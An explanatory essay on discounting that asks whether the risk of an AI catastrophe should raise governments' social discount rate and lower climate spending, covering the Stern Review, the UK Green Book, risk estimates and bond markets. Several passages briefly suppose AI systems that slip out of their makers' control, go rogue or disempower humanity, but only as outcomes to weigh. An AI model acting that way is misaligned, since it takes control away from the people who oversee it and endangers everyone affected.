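# Should the Risk of an AI Catastrophe Raise the Social Discount Rate?

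## How the Stern Review put extinction into the discount rate

Governments discount future benefits, and part of that discount can reflect the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy them. If advanced AI makes that chance much larger than economists have assumed, perhaps governments should raise the discount rate and spend less on projects with distant benefits, such as cutting carbon emissions. Or perhaps they should spend the money on reducing the AI risk.

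The best-known attempt to include human extinction in a discount rate is the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change published in October 2006 by Nicholas Stern, then head of the UK Government Economic Service. Stern concluded that unchecked warming would cost the world the equivalent of at least 5% of its yearly output, now and forever, while avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1%. Economists soon attributed much of the gap between these figures to the low rate at which Stern discounted the future.

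### The Ramsey formula

A social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a government or planner marks down future costs and benefits, measured in consumption. The choice of rate matters far more over a hundred years than over five. A $1,000 benefit a century from now is worth about $247 today at a rate of 1.4%, but about $4 at 5.5%.

Economists usually build the rate from the Ramsey formula:

social discount rate = δ + ηg

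Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. The pure time discount rate, δ, is the part of the social discount rate that reduces the weight given to future wellbeing itself, whatever people's incomes.

Stern sets η at 1, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. He assumes growth of 1.3% a year, which would make people in a century about 3.7 times as rich as people now, so an extra dollar would do them about 27% as much good. The ηg term reflects this difference. He sets δ at 0.1%, which gives a social discount rate of 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%. Growth accounts for nearly all of the total. Without δ, the $1,000 would be worth $273 today instead of $247.

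The formula follows if a planner adds up people's wellbeing over time and gives wellbeing at time t a weight of e^(−δt). If consumption grows at rate g, the value of one more unit of it falls at rate ηg. Multiplying the two effects gives the value of a unit of consumption at time t, which is e^(−(δ + ηg)t) times that of a unit today.

Both δ and η therefore reflect ethical judgements, but different ones. Commenting on the Review, the economist Partha Dasgupta (2006) tied δ to the tradeoff between the wellbeing of future generations and our own, and η to the tradeoff between people "regardless of the date at which they appear on the scene". A planner who doesn't favour the present can still value a dollar for the poor more than a dollar for the rich. Since future people will probably be richer, that planner will discount their consumption even if δ is zero.

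### From a preference to a probability

Stern's case for a low δ starts from the principle that a planner should not count people for less because they are born later. A child born in 2100 will be able to suffer and flourish as much as a child alive today. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who derived the formula, took the same view in 1928, calling the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Stern accepted one reason for a positive δ, which is that future people may never exist.

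To put a number on that idea, Stern treated the end of humanity as the first event in a Poisson process, the standard model of a shock that is equally likely to strike at any moment. The hazard rate δ is the chance of extinction per year, given that humanity has survived so far, so the chance of extinction in a short interval dt is δ × dt. The probability of surviving to time t, S(t), falls at a proportional rate of δ per year, which gives S(t) = e^(−δt).

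This is the same weight that the planner in the Ramsey model puts on wellbeing at time t. An impartial planner who thinks humanity might go extinct therefore maximises the same expression as an impatient planner who is certain it will survive. The impartial planner gives each generation full weight if it exists, multiplies by the probability that it will exist, and counts wellbeing after extinction as zero.

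When δ represents the risk of extinction rather than a preference for the present, its value is a claim about the world that evidence can bear on. Stern spelled out this claim in a table in the Review's technical annex.

| δ (per year) | Chance of extinction within 10 years | Chance of extinction within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.3% |
| 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
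| 1.5% | 13.9% | 77.7% |

Values of δ between 1% and 3% were common in climate economics at the time. If δ is read as a hazard rate, a value of 1.5% a year means that humanity can expect to last another 67 years on average and has roughly a 78% chance of dying out within a century. Few of the economists who used such values believed extinction was that likely, so Stern argued that they needed another justification for them.

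Stern thought that even an extinction risk of 0.1% a year looked high. He said the human race's survival until now would be remarkable if that rate had applied throughout the past. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving the 10,000 years since farming began is about 1 in 22,000. Humanity's survival is good evidence about the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which have threatened people at a fairly steady rate all along, but poor evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which have no long record.

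The welfare economist Yew-Kwang Ng considered Stern's figure at least ten times too high. Reducing it tenfold, to 0.01% a year, implies a chance of extinction of about 1% per century. This correction makes little difference to a climate project. It lowers the social discount rate from 1.4% to 1.31%, which raises the present value of $1,000 in a century from $247 to $270. The correction matters far more for estimating the value of the whole human future, because it raises the expected length of that future from 1,000 years to 10,000.

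All of this depends on the hazard rate being constant, which is a strong assumption for a danger that humanity may face only once, as some expect of the development of superhuman AI.

### The exogeneity condition

Stern made the argument on the condition that the catastrophe is exogenous to the choice being evaluated, meaning that the decision cannot change its likelihood. He illustrated this with a meteorite, which is equally likely to strike whether or not a government taxes carbon. The condition is easy to forget once δ is just a number in a spreadsheet.

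The condition follows from how the planner compares two policies. Expected welfare is the sum over time of S(t) × u(t), where S(t) is the probability that humanity survives to t and u(t) is the wellbeing of the people alive then. If a policy changes wellbeing but not the odds of survival, S(t) is the same weight for both policies and can be folded into the discount rate without distorting the comparison. If the policy also changes survival, the comparison gains a second term: the change in S(t) multiplied by the wellbeing people would have at t if they survived, summed over time. A fixed δ sets that term to zero, so the planner would discount the future for the risk of extinction while ignoring the benefit of reducing that risk.

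So the δ that Stern used to judge climate policy should not include the risk of extinction from climate change, which belongs among the damages that the policy might prevent. Whether a risk is exogenous depends on the decision being made. The danger of nuclear war is exogenous when a government chooses the height of a flood barrier, but not when it negotiates an arms treaty. Similarly, AI risk is exogenous to decisions that don't affect it, but endogenous to decisions by governments and companies about how much to spend on reducing it.

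The reasoning behind δ also poses a problem for Stern's low number. If δ exists because a benefit may fail to arrive for reasons outside the planner's control, extinction is only one such reason. A new technology can make a railway worthless even if humanity survives. Applied consistently, this reasoning justifies a larger markdown for many individual projects than the chance of human extinction alone. An analyst can make that allowance in the forecast of each project's benefits rather than in a discount rate that applies to all projects.

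### Economists who read δ from behaviour

Many economists rejected the starting point. William Nordhaus of Yale, who built the climate model DICE, held that a discount rate should fit the returns people actually demand on their savings and investments. In 2007 he used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2, which at 2% growth gives a social discount rate of 5.5%. Martin Weitzman of Harvard, reviewing Stern's work the same year, suggested a δ of 2%, growth of 2% and an η of 2, which gives 6%.

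On this reading δ describes the impatience that people show, so the 78% in Stern's table doesn't apply to it. Defenders of the behavioural reading argue, on democratic grounds, that a planner should not overrule citizens' own tradeoffs. They also argue that if ordinary investments earn 6%, a government that puts money into a project earning 2% leaves future generations poorer than they could have been. Critics could also point out that in a simple economy where capital earns 4% and productivity does not grow, a planner with Stern's parameters (η = 1 and δ = 0.1%) would have the present generation save 97.5% of its income, far more than any society has saved. Raising η to 2 halves that figure, so part of the dispute over δ was really about η.

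Seven years later, in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, Stern (2013) complained of "serious analytical errors" in the debate and attributed them partly to neglect of the problems with market information. The complaint is persuasive over long horizons, because people not yet born do not trade in today's markets, and a saver's impatience within one life, which partly reflects knowing that he will die, is weak evidence of how one generation ought to treat another. For a twenty-year road scheme, the behavioural economists have the stronger case, because largely the same people pay and benefit.

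The two camps would also handle a new extinction risk differently. An economist who follows Stern would estimate the hazard and add it to δ. An economist who takes the rate from markets would first have to ask whether savers already fear the catastrophe. If they do, interest rates may already include some allowance for it, and adding the hazard would count it twice.

### The catastrophe term in the UK Green Book

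At least one government has written a catastrophe allowance into its official rate. British officials appraise public spending by the rules of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), a manual that the department revises online. Its supplement on discounting, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), issued in February of that year, set the social discount rate at 3.5% for the first thirty years of a project. The sum has an extra letter in it:

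δ (0.5%) + L (1.0%) + ηg (1 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

The Treasury's δ represents pure impatience, which Stern rejected. Its L, for "catastrophic risk", represents roughly what Stern's δ did, but is ten times as large. A benefit of £1 million in thirty years is worth about £356,000 today at the Treasury's 3.5% rate, and would be worth about £477,000 if L were zero. For health benefits, where the guidance leaves out the growth term, L made up two thirds of the 1.5% rate.

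HM Treasury did not mean L as a 1% annual risk of human extinction, which would imply a 63% chance that humanity dies out within a century. It described L as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as disruption from natural disasters, plus a small premium because most projects pay off best when the country is doing well. The guidance also warned that the probability of catastrophic risk can differ significantly across countries. Since the risk of human extinction is the same for every country, L plainly covered much else.

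The same document used Stern's own argument only for projects running beyond fifty years. For these, officials had to repeat the calculation with δ at zero and L unchanged, and the guidance cited the Stern Review as the reason. The resulting rate has the structure Stern wanted, with catastrophe included and impatience left out, but he would have found the catastrophe term far too high.

In December 2025 the government appointed two economists, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, to review the rate. In their June 2026 report, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, they found that L was supposed to contain existential risk, individual mortality risk and the risk of obsolescence, "each in unspecified quantities". They recommended keeping L at 1% but redefining it as a systematic-risk premium, which marks down projects whose benefits come mostly in good times, when people are richer and need them less. Under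 their proposal, the rate would no longer include individual mortality risk, and the forecast of each project's benefits would account for obsolescence.

Freeman and Groom subtract 0.5% from the risk-free part of the discount rate for rare economic disasters, because the prospect of a severe slump gives a prudent society reason to save. A pound set aside is worth more than usual if the people who receive it are poorer than we are. They would also use a lower overall rate, 1.5% instead of 3%, for projects such as pandemic preparedness that pay off most when society is in decline. Stern's extinction term raises the rate instead, because a pound set aside is wasted if nobody survives to use it. A rise in "catastrophic risk" could therefore raise or lower the discount rate, depending on which kind of catastrophe is meant.

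HM Treasury changed its approach to discounting on 28 October 2026. The headline rate fell from 3.5% to 3%, and ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman is a professor. The university's announcement does not break down the new 3%. If the Treasury adopted the reviewers' definition as well as their total, the British rate still has a 1% term called L, but that term no longer includes any probability of human extinction.

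## Whether AI risk can be expressed as a yearly rate

An economist who wants to include AI risk in a discount rate, as Stern did with extinction risk, needs the probability of catastrophe in each year. People who estimate AI risk usually give a single probability for a whole century instead. Converting that to a yearly rate requires assumptions about when the danger begins and whether it ends.

### Ord's 1 in 10

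Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published the best-known estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from AI at 1 in 10. Both figures cover human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects.

In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), Ord explained how he reached his 10% figure for AI risk. He saw about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. He multiplied the two to get 10%.

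Neither judgement is based on a track record. Ord used humanity's long survival to estimate the total natural risk at around 1 in 10,000 per century, a thousandth of his figure for AI, but superhuman AI has no history from which to infer a similar limit.

Ord has since found reasons both to raise and to lower his estimate of AI risk. When he wrote the book, the leading systems learned to win games by playing against themselves and had no information about human values. Language models learn from an enormous body of human writing, so *The Precipice Revisited* says the challenge is now to make them care about ethics, rather than to give them enough information about it. Ord was also reassured that language models are not agents by default, though he expected people to turn them into agents, as companies now have. But he worried that the largest companies on Earth had joined a race to build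 advanced AI and would cut corners on safety. In 2025, when 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation behind the podcast, asked whether his 1 in 10 estimate had gone up or down, he answered "I'm not sure".

In an appendix to *The Precipice*, Ord leaves out the growth term, ηg, when valuing humanity's survival, because having a future at all is not extra money for people who are already rich. He also sets the rate of pure time preference to zero. Ord notes in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* that comparisons between permanent changes to humanity's future are usually extremely sensitive to this rate. He discounts only for the chance of catastrophe. Stern had done much the same for wellbeing, but he held the yearly chance constant, while Ord expects it to change over time, partly because people can act to reduce it.

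Rearranging Stern's survival formula gives the constant hazard rate h that matches a probability p of catastrophe within T years:

h = −ln(1 − p) / T

Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI over a century is equivalent to a constant rate of 0.105% a year, and his estimate of 1 in 6 for all existential risks is equivalent to 0.18% a year. On his numbers, AI alone carries about as much risk as Stern allowed for all causes of extinction combined.

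### Newer estimates

In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did, but the models had probably been trained on published polls, so their agreement adds little evidence.

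The question doesn't specify a time period. An answer of 5% implies a rate of 0.05% a year if the researcher was thinking of the next century, but 0.26% a year if they were thinking of the next twenty years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives forecasts for specific dates, from a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked AI experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. It asked about a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The first two rows below give the median answers. The last two convert them into the average hazard rate within each period, counting from mid-2026 and treating each date as the end of that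 year.

| | To 2030 | To 2050 | To 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Total risk, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Yearly rate within the period, slow progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Yearly rate within the period, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

In the rapid scenario, the yearly rate halves after 2050 but stays well above zero. The scenario assumes that superhuman AI arrives in about 2030, but half of the century's risk falls after 2050. This is some evidence against the view that humanity faces the danger only once, around the time superhuman AI arrives. The evidence is not strong, because the medians at different dates may come from different experts and do not form a single person's forecast.

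Many catastrophes on this scale would also leave most people alive, and a discount for extinction should count only those that nobody survives. In an earlier forecasting tournament, with results from 2023, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity, but a 3% chance of one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. If the same ratio holds for the 2026 panel, its 10% chance of catastrophe implies about a 2.5% chance of extinction. The tournament's superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, put the chance of extinction from AI at only 0.38%.

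Other estimates are much higher. A safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, a September 2026 news story in Tom's Hardware. That is at least 1.05% a year, ten times Stern's rate. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety answered a poll. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, though people who think the risk is low seldom choose to work in those fields.

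Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that no scientific method can settle these odds. People also mean different things by "doom", and their estimates can vary enormously with the wording of the question. In one study, members of the public put existential risk at 5% under one phrasing and at 1 in 15 million under another.

The difference between extinction and disempowerment also matters for Ord's figure. Stern's method counts all wellbeing after the catastrophe as zero, but if humanity permanently lost control to AI and billions of people lived on, a flood barrier would still protect them. Ord's AI estimate therefore implies an extinction rate of at most 0.105% a year, and possibly much less.

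### One-off and lasting risk

Even if the 10% is right and all of it means extinction, converting it to 0.105% a year assumes that the danger is the same in every year of the century and continues afterwards. Many people who worry about AI instead expect a dangerous period of perhaps twenty years while companies develop superhuman AI, followed by safety if humanity survives. A 10% risk within twenty years averages 0.53% a year, but whether the risk continues after that period matters more than the exact rate.

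| Chance that humanity survives | 20 years | 100 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk in the next 20 years, then none | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% risk per century, forever | 98% | 90% | 81% | 35% |
| 10% risk every 20 years, forever | 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |

The first two rows match at 100 years, so both fit Ord's estimate of 1 in 10. The first and third match at 20 years, so both fit the same near-term forecast. Someone who knows only one of these probabilities cannot tell which row applies.

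A one-off 10% risk takes the same 10% off any benefit that comes after the risk has passed, whether in year 30 or year 300, so it doesn't act like a discount rate. A lasting risk takes more off later benefits. The yearly rate equivalent to the one-off risk falls with the horizon, from 0.53% for a benefit 20 years away to 0.105% at 100 years and 0.05% at 200. Using 0.53% throughout would cut the weight on a benefit in year 200 from 90% to 35%.

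The online essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes AI from dangers such as asteroids and nuclear war. The longer humanity lives with nuclear weapons, the more chances there are for a war. But superhuman AI may turn out to be impossible, or humanity may survive its arrival, and either way the danger may not return. The essay quotes Talbot Page's remark that for some hypotheses about catastrophe "there is only one 'trial'", meaning that the feared possibility is either real or not, and waiting another century does not add another trial.

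Which benefits a one-off risk affects depends on when it occurs. If a project's benefits all arrive before superhuman AI does, the risk doesn't reduce them. The 2026 forecasts are far apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if that happens this century. The median in the February poll was 2033 for AI able to automate more than 90% of jobs.

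### Whether the danger will pass

Ord calls the present period the Precipice, and the astronomer Carl Sagan called it a "Time of Perils". Ord thinks it can last only a handful of centuries. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity's chance of surviving another 2,000 years is about 3%, so either people reduce the risk or a catastrophe ends the period. We can't infer from this which will happen, so a planner who wants to know whether the risk will fall needs an account of how people would reduce it.

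Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, has described ways a rich and technically advanced civilisation could reduce its risk of catastrophe. It could protect itself against natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases. Settlements in space would keep a disaster in one place from killing everyone. Governments could jointly build and inspect AI systems that enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction.

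Shulman argues that a rogue AI is most dangerous now, while there is room for explosive growth. In a society that already had trillions of trustworthy AIs, a single rogue one would be vastly outnumbered and have no special advantage. He thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a robust state like this, and he puts the risk of extinction after that at something like 1 in a million per century, leaving aside exotic possibilities.

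Sceptics reply that old threats persist and new ones keep appearing. People have guarded nuclear weapons for eighty years and will have to keep guarding them. An AI that follows its makers' wishes today could later stop doing so, or a hostile group could steal it. Biotechnology becomes cheaper each year, which lets more people build something dangerous, and most of the threats on Ord's list did not exist a century ago. One version of this argument assumes that today's risk is at most ten times the long-run average, which gives a lasting rate of about 1 in 10,000 a year. Humanity could then expect to last roughly another 8,200 years. The philosopher David Thorstad also thinks the evidence that risk will fall is weak.

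The sceptics are right that solving one problem isn't enough, because the total hazard rate stays above zero if AI stops being dangerous but engineered pandemics do not. Shulman's safe state also depends on nearly all powerful AI being trustworthy, and humanity could survive the arrival of superhuman AI without achieving that. Companies and governments might get by with systems they only partly control, and AI would then be a lasting risk, much like nuclear weapons. The experts' forecasts for the years after 2050 are at least consistent with this outcome.

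But the sceptics go too far in treating the long-run rate as a constant. Humanity's prospects can be good even if the risk never disappears, as long as it falls fast enough. If the risk starts at 10% per century and halves every century after that, humanity has an 81% chance of surviving indefinitely, compared with zero if the risk stays at 10%. To defend a constant rate, the sceptics need to show that new threats will always appear as fast as people learn to control old ones. The past hundred years are weak evidence for that.

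### Discounting when the hazard rate is uncertain

Nobody can resolve this dispute today, so a planner has to discount without knowing the hazard rate. Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that the planner should average the possible discount factors rather than the possible rates. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, defines a discount factor as the most that society should give up today for one more unit of consumption at a later date.

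If the hazard rate is equally likely to be 1% a year or zero, the average rate is 0.5%. The chance of surviving 100 years is 37% in the dangerous case and 100% in the safe one, which averages to 68%. A constant rate of 0.38% would give the same result. Over 500 years, the dangerous case adds almost nothing to the average chance of survival, which is just over 50%, and the equivalent constant rate is 0.14%. Over longer periods, the equivalent rate keeps falling towards the lowest rate the planner considers possible, which here is zero.

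The rate falls because survival is evidence that the world is safe. If humanity survives a century, people should lower the probability of the dangerous case from 50% to 27%, and if it survives five centuries, to under 1%. Benefits in the distant future reach people only if humanity survives, and most of the futures in which it survives are the safe ones. Ord likewise concludes in his appendix that the planner should discount the very long run as if humanity lived in the safest plausible world.

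Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that a planner who maximises expected future value instead of expected present value gets the opposite result, with the effective rate rising towards the highest possible one. That puzzle concerns uncertain returns on investment. When the hazard rate is uncertain, averaging the survival probabilities correctly gives the chance that humanity survives.

Even a small chance of lasting safety therefore largely determines the odds of surviving for thousands of years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a probability of 5% or 10% that something will permanently secure humanity's survival, perhaps a benign AI with a lasting advantage over all its rivals, or settlement in space. The figures are subjective, but 5% is enough to make the chance of surviving 10,000 years at least a thousand times what Stern's constant rate of 0.1% a year implies. Uncertainty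 about the rate itself has a similar effect. Someone who finds Stern's rate and Ng's 0.01% equally credible should discount a benefit 10,000 years away at about 0.017% a year, much closer to Ng's figure.

Over the periods that governments usually consider, the effect is smaller. Suppose a planner considers the first and third rows of the survival table equally likely, so that a 10% risk either ends after twenty years or recurs every twenty years. The equivalent constant rate is 0.53% for a benefit 20 years away, 0.29% at 100 years, 0.24% at 200 and 0.08% at 1,000. For a project that pays off within a century, the possibility that AI remains dangerous still accounts for much of the discount.

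## Whether a higher AI risk justifies less climate spending

If AI might end humanity within a few decades, a government could reasonably ask why it should pay now to prevent flooding in 2080. The argument for cutting climate spending has five steps:

1. Most of the benefits of climate spending arrive decades after the money is spent.
2. Those benefits are worth nothing if humanity no longer exists.
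3. Advanced AI makes it more likely that humanity will no longer exist by then.
4. Climate policy cannot change the risk from AI.
5. Governments should therefore spend less on climate than they would if AI posed no risk.

This argument has the same form as Stern's case for a positive δ, with a larger risk, but no economist appears to have defended it in print. The closest discussion may be an online forum post, *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, which compares forecasts of human-level AI, with a median date of 2033, with the earliest dates for climate tipping points. Its author thinks AI is at least as dangerous as climate change and likely to arrive much faster, and asks how to allocate resources. Someone could move money from climate to AI safety for those reasons and still value climate benefits as much as before. The five-step argument makes the stronger claim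 that climate projects are worth less than economists thought, even if no money can make AI safer.

### A project that pays off in fifty years

Suppose a project costs 100 today and prevents damage worth 250 in year 50. At Stern's rate of 1.4%, preventing the damage is worth 124 today, so the project passes a cost-benefit test. If there is also a one-off 10% risk that AI ends humanity before year 50, the benefit arrives in only 90% of cases and is worth 112 today, so the project still passes.

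An analyst who expects the danger to last twenty years might instead convert the 10% into a yearly rate of 0.53% and add that to the discount rate for all fifty years. The benefit is then worth 95, and the project fails the cost-benefit test. But a risk of 0.53% a year for fifty years implies a 23% chance of catastrophe, more than twice the 10% the analyst believes.

| AI risk | Chance that AI has not ended humanity by year 50 | Value today of the damage prevented | Does the project pass? |
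|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 124 | Yes |
| 0.105% a year (10% per century) | 95% | 118 | Yes |
| One-off risk of 10% | 90% | 112 | Yes |
| 0.53% a year (10% every 20 years) | 77% | 95 | No |
| One-off risk of 25% | 75% | 93 | No |

A planner who gives even odds to the one-off 10% risk and the risk that recurs every twenty years would value the benefit at 104, so the project would barely pass. If the planner is certain the risk is one-off, the project fails only once that risk reaches about 19%.

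In general, a one-off risk p lowers the value of all later benefits by the fraction p and no more, however distant they are. Let B₁ and C₁ be the present values of a project's benefits and costs before the danger arrives, and B₂ and C₂ the present values of those that come after it. The project is then worth:

(B₁ − C₁) + (1 − p)(B₂ − C₂)

If the government pays the whole cost at the start, a one-off AI risk of p can make a project fail a cost-benefit test only if its benefits are less than 1/(1 − p) times its cost. For a 10% risk, that threshold is 1.11 times the cost. A project with benefits of three times its cost passes at any risk below 67%.

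The formula also shows why the effect is often smaller than p. Some benefits arrive before the danger does, such as the cleaner air a city gets within a few years of closing a coal plant. Some costs, such as maintaining a sea wall, come after the danger and would not be incurred if everyone had died. If half the cost of the example project, in present value, fell after the danger, the project would pass at any one-off risk below about a third.

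The discount rate matters less when the damage could begin at any time. Karp (2009), in *Sacrifice, discounting and climate policy*, considers how much wellbeing people would give up each year to avoid a permanent loss of 100 units a year. If the loss will certainly begin in 200 years, raising δ from 1% to 3% cuts this sacrifice from 13.5 units to 0.25. If the loss could begin in any year, with an average wait of 200 years, the same increase cuts it only from 33 units to 14. A lasting AI risk would therefore weaken the case for preventing slow, distant warming much more than the case for preventing a sudden climate disaster.

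The analyst also has to avoid counting AI twice. The 1.4% rate already includes Stern's 0.1% for extinction, which amounts to a 5% risk over fifty years. Hazards from separate causes add up, so adding the AI risk is correct if the 0.1% covers only other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, but Stern meant it to cover every cause. The 0.18% a year implied by Ord's 1 in 6 estimate also includes AI, so an analyst who uses that instead should add nothing. For this project the possible error is modest, since removing the 0.1% raises the benefit only from 124 to 131.

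### Which catastrophes make climate benefits worthless

The example treats the whole 10% as a risk of extinction, but estimates of AI risk usually include outcomes that leave many people alive. In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019), the philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo proposes a test for which events belong in δ. A planner may discount for an event if it is exogenous and if, once it has happened, the rest of the future is equally good or bad whichever policy the planner chose.

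Extinction meets the second condition because a carbon tax can't benefit anyone after humanity is extinct. The planner can compare climate policies without deciding how bad extinction is, because it is equally bad under all of them.

Since other events also pass the test, Mintz-Woo argues that δ should be higher than the risk of extinction alone. He took Stern's 0.1% for extinction, then added 0.01% for the chance that people leave Earth and 0.01% for the chance that they stay but live unaffected by climate policy, perhaps under domes, for a total of 0.12%. Some futurists think advanced AI could free people from physical limits altogether, but Mintz-Woo gave this a negligible probability, partly because people have tended to predict AI within 15 to 25 years whenever they were asked. That was a fair criticism of the forecasts available in 2019. He also warned that extinction risk alone could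 become a very poor guide to δ if technology advanced very rapidly, and AI has since advanced that way.

Applied to AI catastrophes, the test gives different answers:

- **Loss of control with survivors.** Survivors still benefit from a cooler climate, so the planner should not discount for this outcome. The exception is a world where the AI systems set the planet's temperature to suit themselves, because today's climate policy then makes no difference afterwards.
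- **Collapse.** Mintz-Woo describes a plague that fails the test because the harm it does depends on how many people earlier policies have left alive. An AI disaster that kills part of humanity fails for a similar reason, because the survivors still have to live with the climate. Suppose it kills half of humanity and halves the incomes of the rest. If climate policy saves each survivor as many dollars as before, and η is 1, each dollar is worth twice as much to them and the total benefit is unchanged. If the savings shrink in line with incomes, the benefit falls by half.
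- **Harm to other species.** Mintz-Woo's estimates count only human wellbeing. A government that also values reefs and forests for their own sake would still gain something from climate policy after human extinction, unless the AI destroyed those too.

This considerably weakens the argument for the cut. The example project is worth 121 instead of 112 if a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe includes only a 2.5% risk of extinction, as the forecasting tournament's ratio suggests, and the other outcomes leave the benefits intact.

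AI could also reduce the value of climate spending by going well, for example by making clean energy or carbon removal very cheap in year 30. This wouldn't pass Mintz-Woo's test, because a carbon tax today would still have prevented damage in the meantime and left less carbon to remove. Earlier policy would be irrelevant only if removal were almost free. An analyst should therefore include cheap decarbonisation in the forecasts of damage and cost, where it could matter more than extinction. A 40% chance that AI halves the damage in year 50 lowers the expected benefit by 20%, which is enough on its own to make the project fail. But AI could also increase the damage by speeding up growth and emissions, and *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) concludes that it does.

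The claim that climate policy cannot change the AI risk is almost exactly true of a single flood barrier, but less certain for climate policy as a whole. Severe warming might leave governments too hostile or distracted to cooperate on AI, which would be a reason to spend more on climate. A high carbon price would make electricity for data centres more expensive and might slow AI development, while subsidies for clean power might speed it up. These effects are speculative and point in different directions, so an ordinary project appraisal can reasonably leave them out.

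### AI risk in market interest rates

AI risk could also enter the discount rate without anyone deciding to add it, because some governments base the rate on bond yields. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) set the rate for judging federal regulations at the thirty-year average of the inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year government bonds, plus 0.3 percentage points. This gave 2%, which replaced the earlier rates of 3% and 7%. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) describes the rate as updating automatically when yields change.

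The government withdrew this guidance in January 2025 and went back to discount rates of 3% and 7%. The American Action Forum, a think tank, quotes OMB as saying that the 2023 proposal would "retain the existing method", which implies that the 3% rate also came from bond yields. For leases and similar decisions, OMB (2026) still bases its rates on forecasts of government bond yields.

Expecting extinction should push those yields up, because people who doubt they will live to spend their savings save less, so borrowers have to offer them more. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) shows that this holds in economists' standard models. The models also predict higher rates if people expect AI to make them much richer, because they then need to save less. With δ at 1% and η at 1, growth of 30% a year would imply an interest rate of 31%.

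In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

More recent evidence also gives little sign that fear of AI has raised rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading AI companies released major models. Long-term US government bond yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated in the 17 cases where forecasters on the website Metaculus had brought forward their predicted date for general AI.

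In the simplest model, such a fall could mean that investors expected slower growth, or that they lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.098 percentage points, nearly all of Stern's allowance for extinction. The extreme outcome need not be bad. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, the first version of the work, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) showed that extinction and unlimited abundance have the same effect on bond prices, because money is useless in both.

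But a change in these extreme probabilities cannot be the full explanation. It would have moved the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds with the same payment date in the same proportion, but the ratio between those prices changed at long maturities. Other economists suggest that AI gains go to wealthy people who save much of their income, or that good news about AI makes government debt safer. Whether yields rise or fall may also depend on the type of AI model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell after releases of closed models and rose after releases of open ones, whose weights anyone can download.

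If investors did become frightened and yields suddenly rose by 0.53 percentage points, a thirty-year average would rise by less than 0.02 points a year. But a government that took its rate directly from current ten-year yields would repeat the mistake in the project example by applying the danger of the next ten years to benefits fifty years away. It also couldn't easily correct the rate, because it couldn't tell from yields how much of a rise came from fear and how much from hope.

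### How much a cut would save

No published carbon price appears to include a probability of AI catastrophe. Such prices usually come from integrated assessment models, which combine a simple model of the climate with one of the economy. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* adds AI to this kind of model as faster productivity growth and a larger share of income for owners of capital, but not as a possible catastrophe. For comparison, it gives an optimal 2025 carbon price of $69 per ton of carbon dioxide in the standard version of DICE, one of these models. A one-off 10% risk of extinction would lower that price by at most about $7 if nothing else in the model changed.

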